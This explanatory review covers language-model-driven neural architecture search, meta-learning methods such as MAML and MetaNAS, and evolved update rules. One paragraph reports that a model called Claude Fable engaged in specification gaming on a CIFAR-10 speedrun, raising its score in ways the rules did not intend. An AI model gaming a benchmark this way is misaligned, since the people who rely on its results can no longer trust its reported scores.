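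At one billion weights, these architectures consistently beat Llama 3.2, Meta's open language model, and designs from Composer, an earlier search system. On downstream tasks, AIRAformer-D was 2.4% more accurate than Llama 3.2, and AIRAhybrid-D was 3.8% more accurate. These gains are more convincing than those of Genesys because they are larger and come from models of a size that people use, but they are the results of the best of a group of 14. The most striking scaling results came from two other designs. AIRAformer-C scaled 54% faster than Llama 3.2, and AIRAhybrid-C scaled 23% faster than Nemotron-2, a hybrid model from NVIDIA.

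Some searches run many experiments within one family of designs. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention and counted 105 of the architectures as state of the art. The best architecture improved on DeltaNet, an established linear attention model, by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 did. With so many attempts, some narrow wins are probably luck, but a margin that large is less likely to be.

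### Why the proposals stop improving

Jeong and colleagues measured how long a language model keeps finding better networks, and whether a conventional search can then improve on its best design. The model proposes up to eight networks at a time. The program trains each for 30% of the planned epochs and returns an updated ranking. The model then summarizes what worked and proposes more. After at most 160 networks, the program fully trains the best eight and keeps the one with the highest validation score. The model then divides this network into slots with interchangeable modules, and aging evolution tries up to 160 combinations.

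The complete system beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks, and the language model's own design had already done so on ten. To test whether the evolutionary search reliably improved the results, Jeong and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times on six tasks. The table gives the average test errors, with statistically significant improvements in bold.

| Task | What the network predicts | Language model alone | After evolutionary search |
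|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | the subject of photographs projected onto a sphere | 47.4% | **45.2%** |
| CIFARTile | a property of four small photographs in a grid | 10.3% | **9.1%** |
| Chesseract | the result of a chess game from the board | 36.6% | **34.6%** |
| NinaPro | hand gestures from muscle signals | 8.1% | 8.2% |
| Language | the language of encoded words | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Darcy Flow | the flow of a fluid through porous material | 0.57% | 0.66% |

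The evolutionary search helped on the three tasks with the most room for improvement. On Spherical, the average gain over ten runs was 2.2 points. The main results come from a single run that gained 6.4 points, which was among the best of the ten. The right-hand column also had up to twice as many candidates as the left, so the table alone cannot show that switching to evolution was better than continuing with the language model. Jeong and colleagues tested this by letting the language model continue for up to 480 networks. With the same total budget, switching to evolution gave better networks for several combinations of task and model, but not for all.

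They suggest that the model stops improving because each proposal is close to a fresh sample, whereas a conventional search systematically recombines parts. But the choice of search algorithm mattered little within the slots, where random search and aging evolution each won on three of the six tasks. Random search reached an error of 11.3% on CIFARTile with 160 networks from the slots, while the best of 1,000 random networks from einspace had an error of 69.1%. The language model's larger contribution was therefore a space in which most combinations are sensible.

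This also makes the search depend on how good the alternatives are. On Darcy Flow, all three of Anthropic's Claude models that Jeong and colleagues tried proposed a Fourier neural operator, a standard design for physics equations. Evolution improved only one of the three, because only that one had slots with a really different way of computing the Fourier layers. Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, wrote some defective alternatives, and its networks got worse on five of the six tasks.

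*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) reports about 100 experiments that a single agent ran over ten weeks, using some 2,400 GPU-hours. The agent's task was to improve an unusual image classifier whose attention compares channels instead of positions in the image. For each experiment, the agent wrote down one proposed change and the reasons for it, edited the code and trained the network. It kept the change if the accuracy beat the best so far and undid it otherwise.

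On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 96.6%, and the first experiment alone contributed 21.4 of those 26.9 points. It added a feed-forward layer to each block, which is a standard part of a transformer. The table covers the first 42 experiments, including that one. Without it, the successes in the top row gained only about 0.5 points each:

| Experiments | Successes | Average gain per success |
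|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 4 | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 5 | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 6 | 0.17 points |

The plateau ended after people gave the agent access to research papers and told it that it could change the code more freely. The share of its experiments that changed the code, rather than just the settings, rose from 5% to 76%. Because the instructions and the access changed together, the result does not show how much the papers helped.

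The agent later got stuck again on ImageNet. Its best change there adapted a low-rank attention layer from Linformer, a published transformer variant, and raised accuracy from a baseline of 77.65% to 77.91%. The next five experiments were small variations on that layer, and all failed. During this stretch the agent called in its notes for a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but next proposed another variation. When it finally tried a different operator, that failed too, and the researchers ended the project.

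The agent also retried some ideas that had failed before, and this sometimes helped. Mixup, a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of images, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it by 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The agent did more harm by building every later change on the current best network and never going back to an abandoned branch. After a bold idea failed, the agent made only cautious proposals for several turns. When it searched the literature, it kept returning to a small set of familiar, well-cited papers.

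Safdar and Saadeldin attribute most of the caution to their own workflow. It kept only changes that beat the current best, which amounts to hill climbing, whereas an evolutionary search keeps a population with several lines of descent. This is their judgement, because they ran only one workflow and so could not measure its effect. They propose keeping a few parallel designs and requiring an untried mechanism at regular intervals.

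The workflow also based each decision on a single training run. The agent never proposed repeating runs with different random seeds, although its instructions listed this as an option. Several accepted changes gained between 0.12 and 0.26 points, little more than the difference a new seed alone can make on CIFAR-10, so some of these gains are probably noise.

### New designs or familiar parts?

*When AI Designs AI* (2026) compares agents' designs with human ones module by module, and distinguishes recombining options within a known design space from expanding that space. Most of the designs described here are recombinations. Genesys produced HierarchicalMamba, which uses two Mamba layers to follow long-range patterns, and another design that extends RetNet with a published method for streaming text. On CIFARTile, evolution repeatedly added published forms of channel attention. Safdar and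 Saadeldin write that their agent selected and adapted published ideas and did not invent them.

Pepe and colleagues' second system, AIRA-Design, had twenty agents write new attention mechanisms for long sequences. The researchers tested these on the Long Range Arena benchmark, where the best came within 2.3% of the human record on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text. The agents beat human designs when they combined existing blocks, but fell slightly short when they had to write the mechanism themselves.

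A search can also report novelty under a fairly loose definition. Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte (2026), in *From Memorization to Creativity*, repeatedly fine-tuned a language model on its own best networks for CIFAR-10. By cycle 18, 97% of the valid networks exceeded 40% accuracy after one epoch, up from 2% in the first cycle, and then progress levelled off. Over 22 cycles, Khalid and colleagues added 455 networks that passed a novelty filter. The filter cuts each program into short overlapping pieces of text and computes

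$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of pieces in two programs. It rejects a network if $J$ is above about 0.9 for any earlier program. Two programs that share 80 of 100 distinct pieces have a $J$ of 0.8, so both would pass. This removes near-copies, but a network can pass with a small edit to an old design. The accepted networks ranged from single compact blocks to deep networks with skip connections, all of which are familiar types.

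Training data could help a language model by supplying general knowledge that human designers also use, such as which layers suit images. It could also contain solutions to the benchmark itself, in which case a good score would be weak evidence of how well the model would do on a new problem.

Seven of the 17 tasks in the study by Jeong and colleagues test whether the method depends on recognising the benchmark. The language model was told only the shapes of the data, the loss and a placeholder name. It could inspect the data, but it identified the real subject only for chess. On these tasks the complete system had an average error of 13.1%, compared with 15.0% for the best of six conventional searches on each task. So the method works without a recognisable benchmark, although general knowledge of architectures still helps it. It had the best result on three of these seven tasks and on eight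 of the ten that were not disguised. Recall might explain part of that difference, but the baselines for the seven disguised tasks were also stronger, because each was the best of several methods.

Safdar and Saadeldin chose channel attention partly because a language model would have seen little of it in training. Their agent found that one attention head worked better than several, contrary to the usual advice for ordinary attention. It first found this by experiment, before it had access to papers, though published work had already suggested the same thing. Safdar and Saadeldin leave open whether such rediscoveries come from something like intuition or from patterns in the training data.

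### When the agent edits the training script

Some of these agents can change much more than the network. In Autoresearch, a benchmark that Pepe and colleagues also used, an agent edits a script that trains a small language model for five minutes. Under the rules in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may change the architecture, the update rule, the schedule, the starting weights, the batch size and the details of the training loop. It may not change the data, the evaluation code or the time limit. The score is bits per byte, the average number of bits the trained model needs to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better.

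The best agent in AIRA-Design, based on Claude Opus 4.5, reached 0.968 and beat the published record. A score like this combines the effects of the network, the learning procedure and the speed of the code, so it cannot show how much each contributed.

*AlphaLab* (2026) gives a detailed example from a similar task, with a limit of 100 million weights. It compares the winning scripts of two agents, one based on Claude Opus and the other on OpenAI's GPT-5.2:

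| | Claude Opus | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Bits per byte** | 0.758 | 0.970 |
| **Network** | wide and shallow, 98.2 million weights | smaller, with a more compact form of attention |
| **Vocabulary** | 32,768 pieces of words | 256 single bytes |
| **Update rule** | AdamW | AdamW |
| **Learning-rate schedule** | cosine | cosine |

The vocabulary was probably the most important difference. Each token in the Opus script covered about 5.4 bytes of text, so at 163,000 tokens per second the script processed nearly 900,000 bytes per second. The Opus agent also tried Muon, a newer update rule, but those runs scored between 0.83 and 1.08. They used different networks and ran more slowly, so they are not a fair test of Muon. In its notes, the agent described speed as the strongest predictor of the score. It searched over learning procedures too, but its winning script kept a standard one.

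Two controls by Jeong and colleagues show how hard it is to separate the recipe from the network. In one, they kept the language model's first network for Spherical and tuned only its training recipe, which cut the error from 77.3% to 68.4%. Searching over both cut it to 45.1%, so the architecture appears to matter most. In the other, they retrained their final networks with the recipe from einspace:

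| Task | einspace network, einspace recipe | Final network, einspace recipe | Final network, own recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 66.4% | 58.8% | 38.7% |
| CIFARTile | 37.2% | 18.0% | 8.5% |
| Chesseract | 38.1% | 30.8% | 31.4% |

On Spherical, only 7.5 of the 27.7 points of improvement remained after the training recipe changed. About two-thirds of the improvement remained on CIFARTile, and all of it remained on Chesseract. The results of the controls are compatible, because a network chosen under one recipe will tend to suit that recipe and may do badly under another.

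Recipes that an agent finds on one task may also fail on the next. In the study by Safdar and Saadeldin, three training choices had opposite effects on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including mixup and label smoothing, which makes the correct answers slightly less certain. The network had also grown from about 6 million to 22 million weights, so either the new dataset or the larger network could be responsible. The agent kept the old settings until people told it to tune them again.

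The nanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model efficiently. On one track, the network and the data are fixed, and contestants can change only the update rule and related settings. Prime Intellect, an AI company, found that agents on this track were very good at sweeping through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Some could spend hours on the same few settings.

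More recent models may be less limited. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on a contest to train a CIFAR-10 classifier as fast as possible, scoring each solution over 200 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 gained mostly by shortening the training schedule from 10.5 epochs to between 9 and 9.75. Claude Fable, a newer model, introduced other changes, including a different pooling step and faster code for the update rule. As the title indicates, Fable also engaged in specification gaming, which means raising a score in ways the rules did not intend. Repeating the runs reduces the effect of luck on the score but cannot detect such gains, so someone also has to read the winning script.

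## Is architecture search a form of meta-learning?

Architecture search is formally a kind of meta-learning, because both solve the same two-level problem. But it usually scores candidates on a single dataset, so an architecture can score well even if it would learn poorly on other data. How close a search comes to learning how to learn depends on the tasks it uses for scoring and on how much of a learning procedure an architecture can contain.

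### One formula for three kinds of search

Let $p$ stand for whatever the outer loop changes, and suppose there are $M$ tasks, each with its own training and validation data. The outer loop solves

$$\min_p \sum_{i=1}^{M} L^{(i)}_{\text{val}}\big(w_i(p),\,p\big)$$

where $w_i(p)$ stands for the weights that training reaches on task $i$ with $p$ in place. If $p$ is a network's structure, this is architecture search. If $p$ is the starting weights, it is MAML, the method of Finn, Abbeel and Levine. If $p$ is the set of numbers inside a function that turns gradients into weight changes, it is a learned optimiser.

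Hospedales and colleagues write almost the same formula, but in place of $w_i(p)$ they use the weights with the lowest possible training loss. That works for structure but not for starting weights or update rules, because the weights that minimize a loss don't depend on where training starts or which rule it follows. Starting weights and update rules matter only because real training stops early or settles in one of the loss's many low points.

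Hospedales and colleagues count architecture search as meta-learning when the outer loop optimises an explicit objective end to end, and they exclude random search over training settings. DARTS meets this definition and random search over the same cells presumably does not, but Li and Talwalkar found that the two produce networks of similar accuracy. Whether a search counts as meta-learning is therefore a poor guide to what it has achieved.

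### Starting weights that train quickly

MAML looks for starting weights $w_0$ from which one gradient step, or a few, gives good results on a new task. With one step of size $s$, the problem is

$$\min_{w_0} \sum_i L^{(i)}_{\text{val}}\big(w_0 - s\,\nabla L^{(i)}_{\text{train}}(w_0)\big)$$

A toy network with one weight and two tasks shows how this differs from ordinary training on all the tasks together. Task A has the loss $w^2/2$, which is lowest at 0, and task B has the loss $2(w-10)^2$, which is lowest at 10. For simplicity, each task uses the same loss for training and validation. With a step size of 0.2, one step on task A covers a fifth of the distance to its best weight, and one step on task B covers four fifths.

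| Starting weight | How it was chosen | Total loss before the step | Total loss after one step on each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | lowest total loss without any step | 40 | 20.8 |
| 5 | MAML, ignoring second derivatives | 62.5 | 10 |
| 2 | full MAML | 130 | 6.4 |

The full method starts close to the solution of task A, where learning is slow, because one gradient step can correct a bad start on task B. Its starting point is the worst of the three before training and the best afterwards. The middle row shows what Finn and colleagues call the first-order approximation, which leaves out how a change in the starting weight alters the gradient step.

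DARTS uses the same trick in its trial training step but differentiates with respect to the architecture parameters instead of the starting weights. MAML's outer loss measures the intended result directly, because a short run of gradient descent is the training the network will get on a new task. DARTS instead uses its single step to approximate the result of hundreds of epochs of training.

### Why one task is not enough

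Hospedales and colleagues quote Sebastian Thrun's definition, under which a system learns to learn if its performance on tasks from some family improves with the number of tasks it has seen. An architecture search on CIFAR-10 may train thousands of networks, but all on one task. If the next search starts from scratch on another dataset, it gains nothing from the first.

Clune explains that people often call architecture search meta-learning because its outer loop produces networks that are better at learning. With one dataset, "better at learning" can mean that the structure suits the data. Convolution, for example, assumes that neighbouring values are related, so a network does not have to learn this from photographs. The assumption is of little use in data where neighbours have no special relation.

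A structure found on one dataset can still work on others, as the NASNet cells did when Zoph and colleagues moved them from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. But their search scored cells only on CIFAR-10, so the transfer was a side effect. To reward transfer, a search has to score each structure on more than one task.

### Searching for structures that adapt

Few-shot learning is a natural setting for meta-learning because it supplies many small tasks. In a "5-way, 1-shot" task, a network sees one labelled image from each of five classes and must then classify new images from those classes. The tasks usually come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, or MiniImagenet, a small selection of ImageNet photographs. The classes in the test tasks do not appear in the training tasks.

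Auto-Meta, a 2018 method by Jaehong Kim and colleagues, ran meta-learning inside an architecture search. Each candidate learned its own starting weights from many tasks before it was scored, and the search took on the order of 100 GPU-days. *Efficient Automatic Meta Optimization Search for Few-Shot Learning* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) shared weights between candidates and cut the search to one or two GPU-days. The best architecture it found on Mini-ImageNet also gave competitive results on Omniglot.

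Elsken, Staffler and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning of Neural Architectures for Few-Shot Learning*, merged the two searches in a method called MetaNAS. It learns starting weights and starting architecture parameters together:

1. Draw several tasks and give each a copy of the shared weights and architecture parameters.
2. On each task, take a few gradient steps on both, using the same handful of examples.
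3. Move the shared values a small distance towards the values that each task reached.
4. Repeat with new tasks.

The third step comes from REPTILE, a simpler relative of MAML that needs no second derivatives. On a new task, MetaNAS takes the same few steps and then removes the weak operations, so each task can have its own architecture.

Removing operations from a DARTS supernet normally damages it so much that the remaining network needs retraining, which would be impractical for hundreds of tiny tasks. MetaNAS therefore gradually sharpens the mixture of operations during the steps on each task by lowering a temperature, while the network's weights adjust. It chooses each node's inputs in the same way. Since a node should keep two inputs, the method gives every possible pair of inputs a share of the mixture.

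Elsken and colleagues trained three kinds of network with REPTILE and the same code, each with between 108,000 and 137,000 weights:

| Test accuracy | Hand-designed network from REPTILE | Auto-Meta | MetaNAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 1 example each | 89.3% | 95.6% | 94.4% |
| Omniglot, 20 classes, 5 examples each | 97.0% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 1 example each | 48.2% | 50.5% | 54.9% |
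| MiniImagenet, 5 classes, 5 examples each | 67.0% | 68.5% | 71.1% |

Both searches beat the hand-designed network in every comparison, and MetaNAS needed only about a week on one graphics processor. Because the code and the meta-learning method were the same, the differences come from the structures. Adapting the structure to each task seems to have mattered less. MetaNAS typically settled on a few structures across the tasks, and Elsken and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these benchmarks need little adaptation.

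They then took the most common structure, enlarged it to 1.1 million weights, and trained it for longer with stronger regularisation. It reached 63.1% with one example per class and 79.5% with five, compared with 61.8% and 77.6% for LEO, a method with 36.5 million weights. This was the best published result at the time, but the rise from 54.9% to 63.1% came from the larger size and the changes to training, and it was larger than the gain from the search.

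MetaNAS fits Thrun's definition, because experience of many tasks improves learning on new ones. But the new tasks are very similar to the old ones. Hospedales and colleagues point out that switching between different kinds of animal photos in MiniImagenet is a weak test, and that the accuracy of meta-learners often drops sharply when the type of image changes. The inner loop of MetaNAS is also gradient descent, so the search finds architectures that suit a short run of gradient descent.

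### Carrying experience from one search to the next

Experience from earlier searches can also make a new search faster. In *Warm-starting DARTS using meta-learning*, Grobelnik and Vanschoren (2022) searched on five image datasets: aircraft, flowers, birds, textures and a reduced ImageNet. From each search they kept a partly finished cell with three candidate operations on every arrow. For a new dataset, they continued the search from the partly finished cell of the most similar earlier dataset. They judged similarity by measuring which weights of a fixed, pretrained network matter most for each dataset.

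This cut search time by about 60%, for example from 4.7 hours to 1.6 on the aircraft images. The accuracy results are mixed. The baseline was a finished cell copied from the most similar dataset. When the new search inherited both the earlier weights and the candidate operations, its networks beat this baseline on all five datasets, by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points. When it inherited only the operations, its networks did better than the baseline on three datasets and worse on birds and textures. A shared starting cell from three datasets raised accuracy on aircraft from 78.3% to 79.7% and lowered it on birds from 59.1% to 57.8%. Gains this small are hard to separate from the variation between training runs.

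Grobelnik and Vanschoren attribute some of the losses to a shared starting cell that was too restrictive. It offered little besides two kinds of convolution, skip connections and the zero operation. They trained every final network from random weights for 300 epochs, so the method learns where to start the architecture search, but the networks it finds still learn in the ordinary way.

### Learning without changing the weights

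Besides suiting gradient descent, a structure can let a network learn while all its weights stay fixed. Suppose that in each task the answer is the input times a constant, and the constant differs between tasks. A recurrent network could keep two running totals, one of input times answer and one of the input squared. After the examples (1, 3) and (2, 6), the totals are 15 and 5. Their ratio is 3, so for a new input of 5 the network outputs 15. In the next task the totals start from zero again, and the network computes the new constant with the same weights.

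The network stores what it learns from each set of examples in its activations, the values it computes as it runs. To learn this way, it needs a structure with a connection that carries the totals from one example to the next and a way to multiply and divide two of its own values. If a network processes each example separately, no choice of weights will let it do this.

Clune describes recurrent networks of this kind as one of the two main families of meta-learning, along with methods like MAML. A recurrent network can in principle carry out any computation, so its weights could encode any learning algorithm, including one better than gradient descent. An outer loop sets the weights by training on many tasks. On simple reinforcement learning problems, such networks have learned when to explore and when to use the information they already have.

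Learning in activations has limits. Gregor (2020), in *Finding online neural update rules by learning to remember*, estimates that a standard recurrent network can remember perhaps hundreds of steps. Attention extends this by storing past inputs in slots and looking them up, and Gregor regards the slots as a special kind of quickly changing weight. Hospedales and colleagues report that networks that learn in their activations tend to do worse than gradient-based methods on unfamiliar kinds of task and struggle to absorb a large training set. Finn and colleagues found that MAML beat the recurrent approach at few-shot classification, and a MAML network can keep improving with further gradient steps.

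If a network's structure determines what it can learn through its activations, then a search could score structures on that ability. The search would have three levels. The outermost would choose a structure, the middle one would train its weights across many tasks, and at the innermost the network would adapt to one task as it runs.

A small evolutionary experiment from 2015 comes close. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Clune evolved the connections of small networks that had to learn, during their lifetimes, which foods were nutritious and which were poisonous in summer and in winter. Some neurons could turn learning up or down in other parts of the network. When selection penalized each connection, evolution produced more modular networks, which learned new associations faster and forgot fewer old ones. The networks learned by changing their weights according to a rule the researchers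 had written, so the search improved the structure around a given rule.

Clune calls such ingredients the "materials" of a learner. In one of his group's designs, each weight has a part that the outer loop sets and a part that changes as the network runs, growing when the neurons it connects are active together. These networks did better than standard recurrent ones on some problems that require remembering a lot of information. People chose the materials in these experiments, but Clune expects searches to eventually choose them too.

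Searches over language model designs already reward learning through activations to some extent. Predicting the next word is easier for a network that picks up names and patterns from earlier in the same text, so a design that does this well gets a better score. The score also depends on what the model stored in its weights during training, and it doesn't separate the two kinds of learning.

### Structures that already hold the answer

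At the opposite extreme, a search can find structures that need almost no learning. Gaier and Ha (2019), in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks*, removed weight training from the search. They gave every connection in a network the same weight, tested the network with six values of that weight between −2 and 2, and averaged the scores. The mutations were NEAT's two structural ones and a change to a neuron's activation function. The search also favoured networks with fewer connections.

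Gaier and Ha compared the results with hand-designed networks on three control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged robot walk, and driving a simulated racing car. The table shows average scores, and higher is better.

| Task | Network | Separate random weights | One shared random weight | Best shared weight | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | searched | 57 | 515 | 723 | 932 |
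| Pole | hand-designed | 21 | 7 | 8 | 918 |
| Walker | searched | −46 | 51 | 261 | 332 |
| Walker | hand-designed | −129 | −107 | −35 | 347 |
| Car | searched | −69 | 375 | 608 | 893 |
| Car | hand-designed | −82 | −85 | −37 | 906 |

With one shared random weight, the searched networks did useful things, unlike the hand-designed ones. On the pole task, for example, the wiring always pushes the cart back towards the centre of the track. But the searched networks failed when each connection got its own random weight, because they need the weights to be consistent with one another, especially in sign. Gaier and Ha first tried searching with separate random weights. At one point this seemed to work, until they found a bug that had given every connection the same value.

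On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a searched network reached 91.9% accuracy with its best shared weight, about the same as linear regression with thousands of trained weights (91.6%). A small convolutional network with trained weights reaches 99.3%.

Containing a solution does not make these structures better learners. After training, the searched control networks scored about the same as the hand-designed ones. On MNIST, gradient-free methods found better weights for the searched network than gradient descent did. Gaier and Ha suspect that the unusual mix of activation functions makes such networks harder to train by gradient descent. They describe their goal as fundamentally different from that of architecture search, which looks for networks that train well.

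*What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) shows in another way that choosing structure can replace training the weights. The method starts with a standard network with random weights, which it never changes. It gives each connection a score, keeps only the highest-scoring connections, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. The remaining network performs well, but only with the particular random weights it was chosen for. In both studies the outer loop did the learning and stored the result in the wiring, so a search that does this with a single task has learned that task.

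### Clune's three aims

Clune's essay separates these possibilities. It divides the work of producing general AI automatically into three aims, which he calls pillars:

- meta-learning architectures;
- meta-learning the learning algorithms;
- generating effective learning environments, including the training data and the order in which a learner meets it.

In terms of the formula, the first two aims change $p$, and the third changes the tasks in the sum. Clune arrives at the third aim by asking which tasks a meta-learner should train on. Meta-learning automates the design of the learning algorithm but leaves researchers to design the tasks, and he argues that a program should do that too. A fixed environment limits what any learner can learn. He writes that no amount of playing Go against itself will teach an agent to drive or write poetry.

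He has two main reasons for expecting this to work. Learned systems have repeatedly replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision and other fields, and evolution has produced human intelligence from simple beginnings. He acknowledges that evolution used an unfathomable amount of computation, and that nobody knows how to score an environment generator. A direct test of intelligence would give a search no guidance at the start. Selecting bacteria by their IQ scores, for instance, would achieve nothing.

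Clune also expected automatic search to replace the design of architectures by hand over the following years and decades. So far this has not happened in language models, which use some parts found by search but no complete architecture found that way. The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that most research has gone into learning algorithms, less into architecture search, and very little into environments.

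### Does evolution already learn to learn?

The methods above all have an explicit outer loop. In *Population-Based Evolution Optimizes a Meta-Learning Objective*, Frans and Witkowski (2021) argue that an evolving population can meta-learn without one. In their account, mutation followed by selection is a form of learning, so a candidate has learned to learn if its descendants improve quickly. Selection favors such candidates even when scores measure only present performance, because genes survive through descendants.

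Suppose red candidates score higher than blue ones and have 1.5 times as many children, but half of the red children carry a fatal mutation. The ratio of red to blue then shrinks by a quarter in every generation, and after five generations it is about 24% of its original value. Blue can overtake red this way only if several lines of descent survive side by side, because a program that keeps only the best candidate in each generation would discard blue at the start.

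Frans and Witkowski tested the idea on candidates made of two numbers. The first is the score, and the second sets how much the score changes in each mutation but does not itself count toward the score. In a large population, the second number rose steadily and progress sped up. When only the best candidate survived each generation, scores were higher at first, but the second number showed no trend. The large population eventually overtook this greedy search.

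In another experiment, candidates occupied squares on a grid where only certain squares had any value, and the values changed every ten generations. The population learned to place some of its children exactly as far away as the neighbouring squares that had value. When the values never changed, it learned to mutate as little as possible. The argument therefore depends on a changing goal as well as a large population.

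The last experiment evolved networks to move a robot arm to a target that changed every 50 generations, then gave them 50 generations on a new target. The pre-evolved population averaged −2.97, where zero is perfect, compared with −9.98 for evolution from scratch. But the best candidate from scratch scored −2.24, better than the pre-evolved population's best of −2.96. The pre-evolved candidates had become reliable but explored less.

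Lu, Towers and Foerster (2023), in *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution*, extend the argument to higher orders. A third number could set how much the second one changes, a fourth could set how much the third changes, and so on. They prove, in a simple setting, that population-based evolution implicitly improves all of these levels, and they report better time series forecasts with such higher-order methods.

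*Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (Clune, Misevic et al., 2008) is evidence against the general claim that evolution improves its own ability to adapt. The study used digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves and compete. The researchers measured which mutation rate led to the most adaptation, then let the rate evolve, and it settled far below that value. Evolution found a nearly ideal rate on a simplified fitness landscape with no valleys between the peaks, but not after the researchers added valleys. A high mutation rate harms many offspring immediately, while the benefit of crossing a valley comes late and rarely.

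Other evidence suggests that the outcome depends on the environment. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes simulations by Earl and Deem in which evolution favoured larger mutations when the environment shifted faster or further. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which Barnett and colleagues (2025) forced bacterial populations to switch repeatedly between two ways of life. One line evolved a stretch of DNA that mutates easily and works as a switch between them.

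Evolutionary architecture searches mostly lack the conditions that Frans and Witkowski set out. Aging evolution uses one dataset, so its goal never changes, and its designers fix the mutations in advance, so a candidate cannot pass on a better way of mutating. A weaker effect may remain. Each network stays in the population for only 100 cycles, and its line survives only if its mutated copies also score well, which should favour cells that tolerate small changes. Even then, the search would get better at finding networks, but each network would still learn its weights by the same gradient descent.

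## Can the same kind of search find update rules instead of networks?

With few changes, the methods of architecture search can also find update rules. Each candidate is a formula or short program that turns gradients into weight changes. A mutation edits part of it, and the score is usually the accuracy a small, fixed network reaches after training with the rule. Such searches have found rules that beat the standard ones on the tasks used for scoring, but many of the gains shrink, and some disappear, on new tasks or against well-tuned baselines.

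### From momentum to a sign rule

Written as a graph, gradient descent with momentum has three inputs: the new gradient $g$, the old running average $m$ and the learning rate $\eta$. One node mixes the gradient and the old average in shares of 0.1 and 0.9. Its output goes back into storage for the next step and also into a second node, which multiplies it by the learning rate to give the step. If each node becomes one line of a program, a mutation can insert a line, delete a line or change one of a line's arguments. Two mutations then turn momentum into a rule that uses only the sign of the average, which is +1 or −1:

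| | Momentum | After inserting a line | After changing one argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | $m = 0.9m + 0.1g$ | unchanged | unchanged |
| **Sign** | – | $s = \text{sign}(m)$ | unchanged |
| **Step** | $\eta \times m$ | unchanged | $\eta \times s$ |

The inserted line has no effect at first, because nothing uses $s$. A search that discarded such lines could never make the second change. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) therefore allowed them in their programs, and by the end of a search about 70% of the lines had no effect.

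The second mutation changes the rule abruptly. Suppose two weights have averages of 1.1 and 0.017, and the learning rate is 0.01. Momentum moves them by 0.011 and 0.00017, while the sign rule moves both by 0.01. Like AdamW, the sign rule evens out gradients of very different sizes, but it doesn't store a second average. It also gives a full step to weights whose gradients are mostly noise. Chen and colleagues trained a standard vision transformer on ImageNet, and it reached 79.5% accuracy with this rule and 80.1% with AdamW. With Lion, the rule their search found a few mutations further on, it reached 80.8%.

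### Early attempts

Yoshua Bengio, Samy Bengio and Jocelyn Cloutier worked on learning the update rule as early as 1991. In 1994 they used genetic programming, which evolves formulas, to find a rule for a network of four neurons. The formulas could use only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. David Chalmers, also around 1990, restricted the rule to a weighted sum of four quantities available at a connection and their six pairwise products, so that evolution had to find only the coefficients. For a network with one layer, ordinary gradient descent is one of these rules, with coefficients of 1 for input times correct answer, −1 for input times output, and 0 for everything else.

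*Meta-Learning Evolutionary Artificial Neural Networks* (Abraham, 2004) describes a scheme that evolves learning rules, architectures and weights on three time scales. Weights evolve fastest, architectures more slowly and learning rules slowest, because a rule's score depends on how well many different networks learn with it. Abraham adds that the order can change if, for example, researchers know more about good architectures than about good rules, in which case they can put architectures on the slowest level.

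Such a search takes a lot of computation because it is nested. Abraham's experiments used 40 candidates over 40 generations, or 1,600 networks. If a search over rules were as large and each rule needed its own architecture search, the total would be 1,600 × 1,600, or about 2.6 million trained networks. Abraham instead replaced the level of learning rules with four existing training algorithms and evolved settings such as the learning rate. The resulting networks had lower errors than hand-designed ones on three forecasting problems, but the search used the test error as its score, so these gains are probably overstated.

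### Neural Optimizer Search

Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, took the recurrent controller that had written architectures as strings and had it write update rules. Each group of five choices selects two quantities, a function to apply to each, and a way of combining the results:

$$\Delta w = \lambda \; b\big(u_1(op_1),\, u_2(op_2)\big)$$

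Here $\lambda$ is the learning rate, $op_1$ and $op_2$ are the quantities, $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the functions, and $b$ combines them. The quantities include the gradient, its square and cube, running averages of these, signs, and small multiples of the weight. Adam, the basis of AdamW, fits in one group, which leaves the running average of the gradient unchanged, takes the square root of the running average of its square, and divides the first by the second. A rule has up to four groups, and a later group can use the output of an earlier one. The resulting spaces held between $10^6$ and $10^{11}$ rules.

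To score a rule, the program trained a network with two convolutional layers on CIFAR-10. It tried seven learning rates for one epoch each, trained for five epochs with the best one, and used the validation accuracy as the reward. Scoring took less than ten minutes per rule, and a search usually finished within a day on 100 ordinary processors. Bello and colleagues then tested the best few dozen rules for up to 300 epochs on a much larger network.

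The controller kept producing formulas that check whether the gradient and its running average have the same sign. One of these rules, PowerSign, is

$$\Delta w = \lambda\, e^{\,\text{sign}(g)\,\text{sign}(m)}\, g$$

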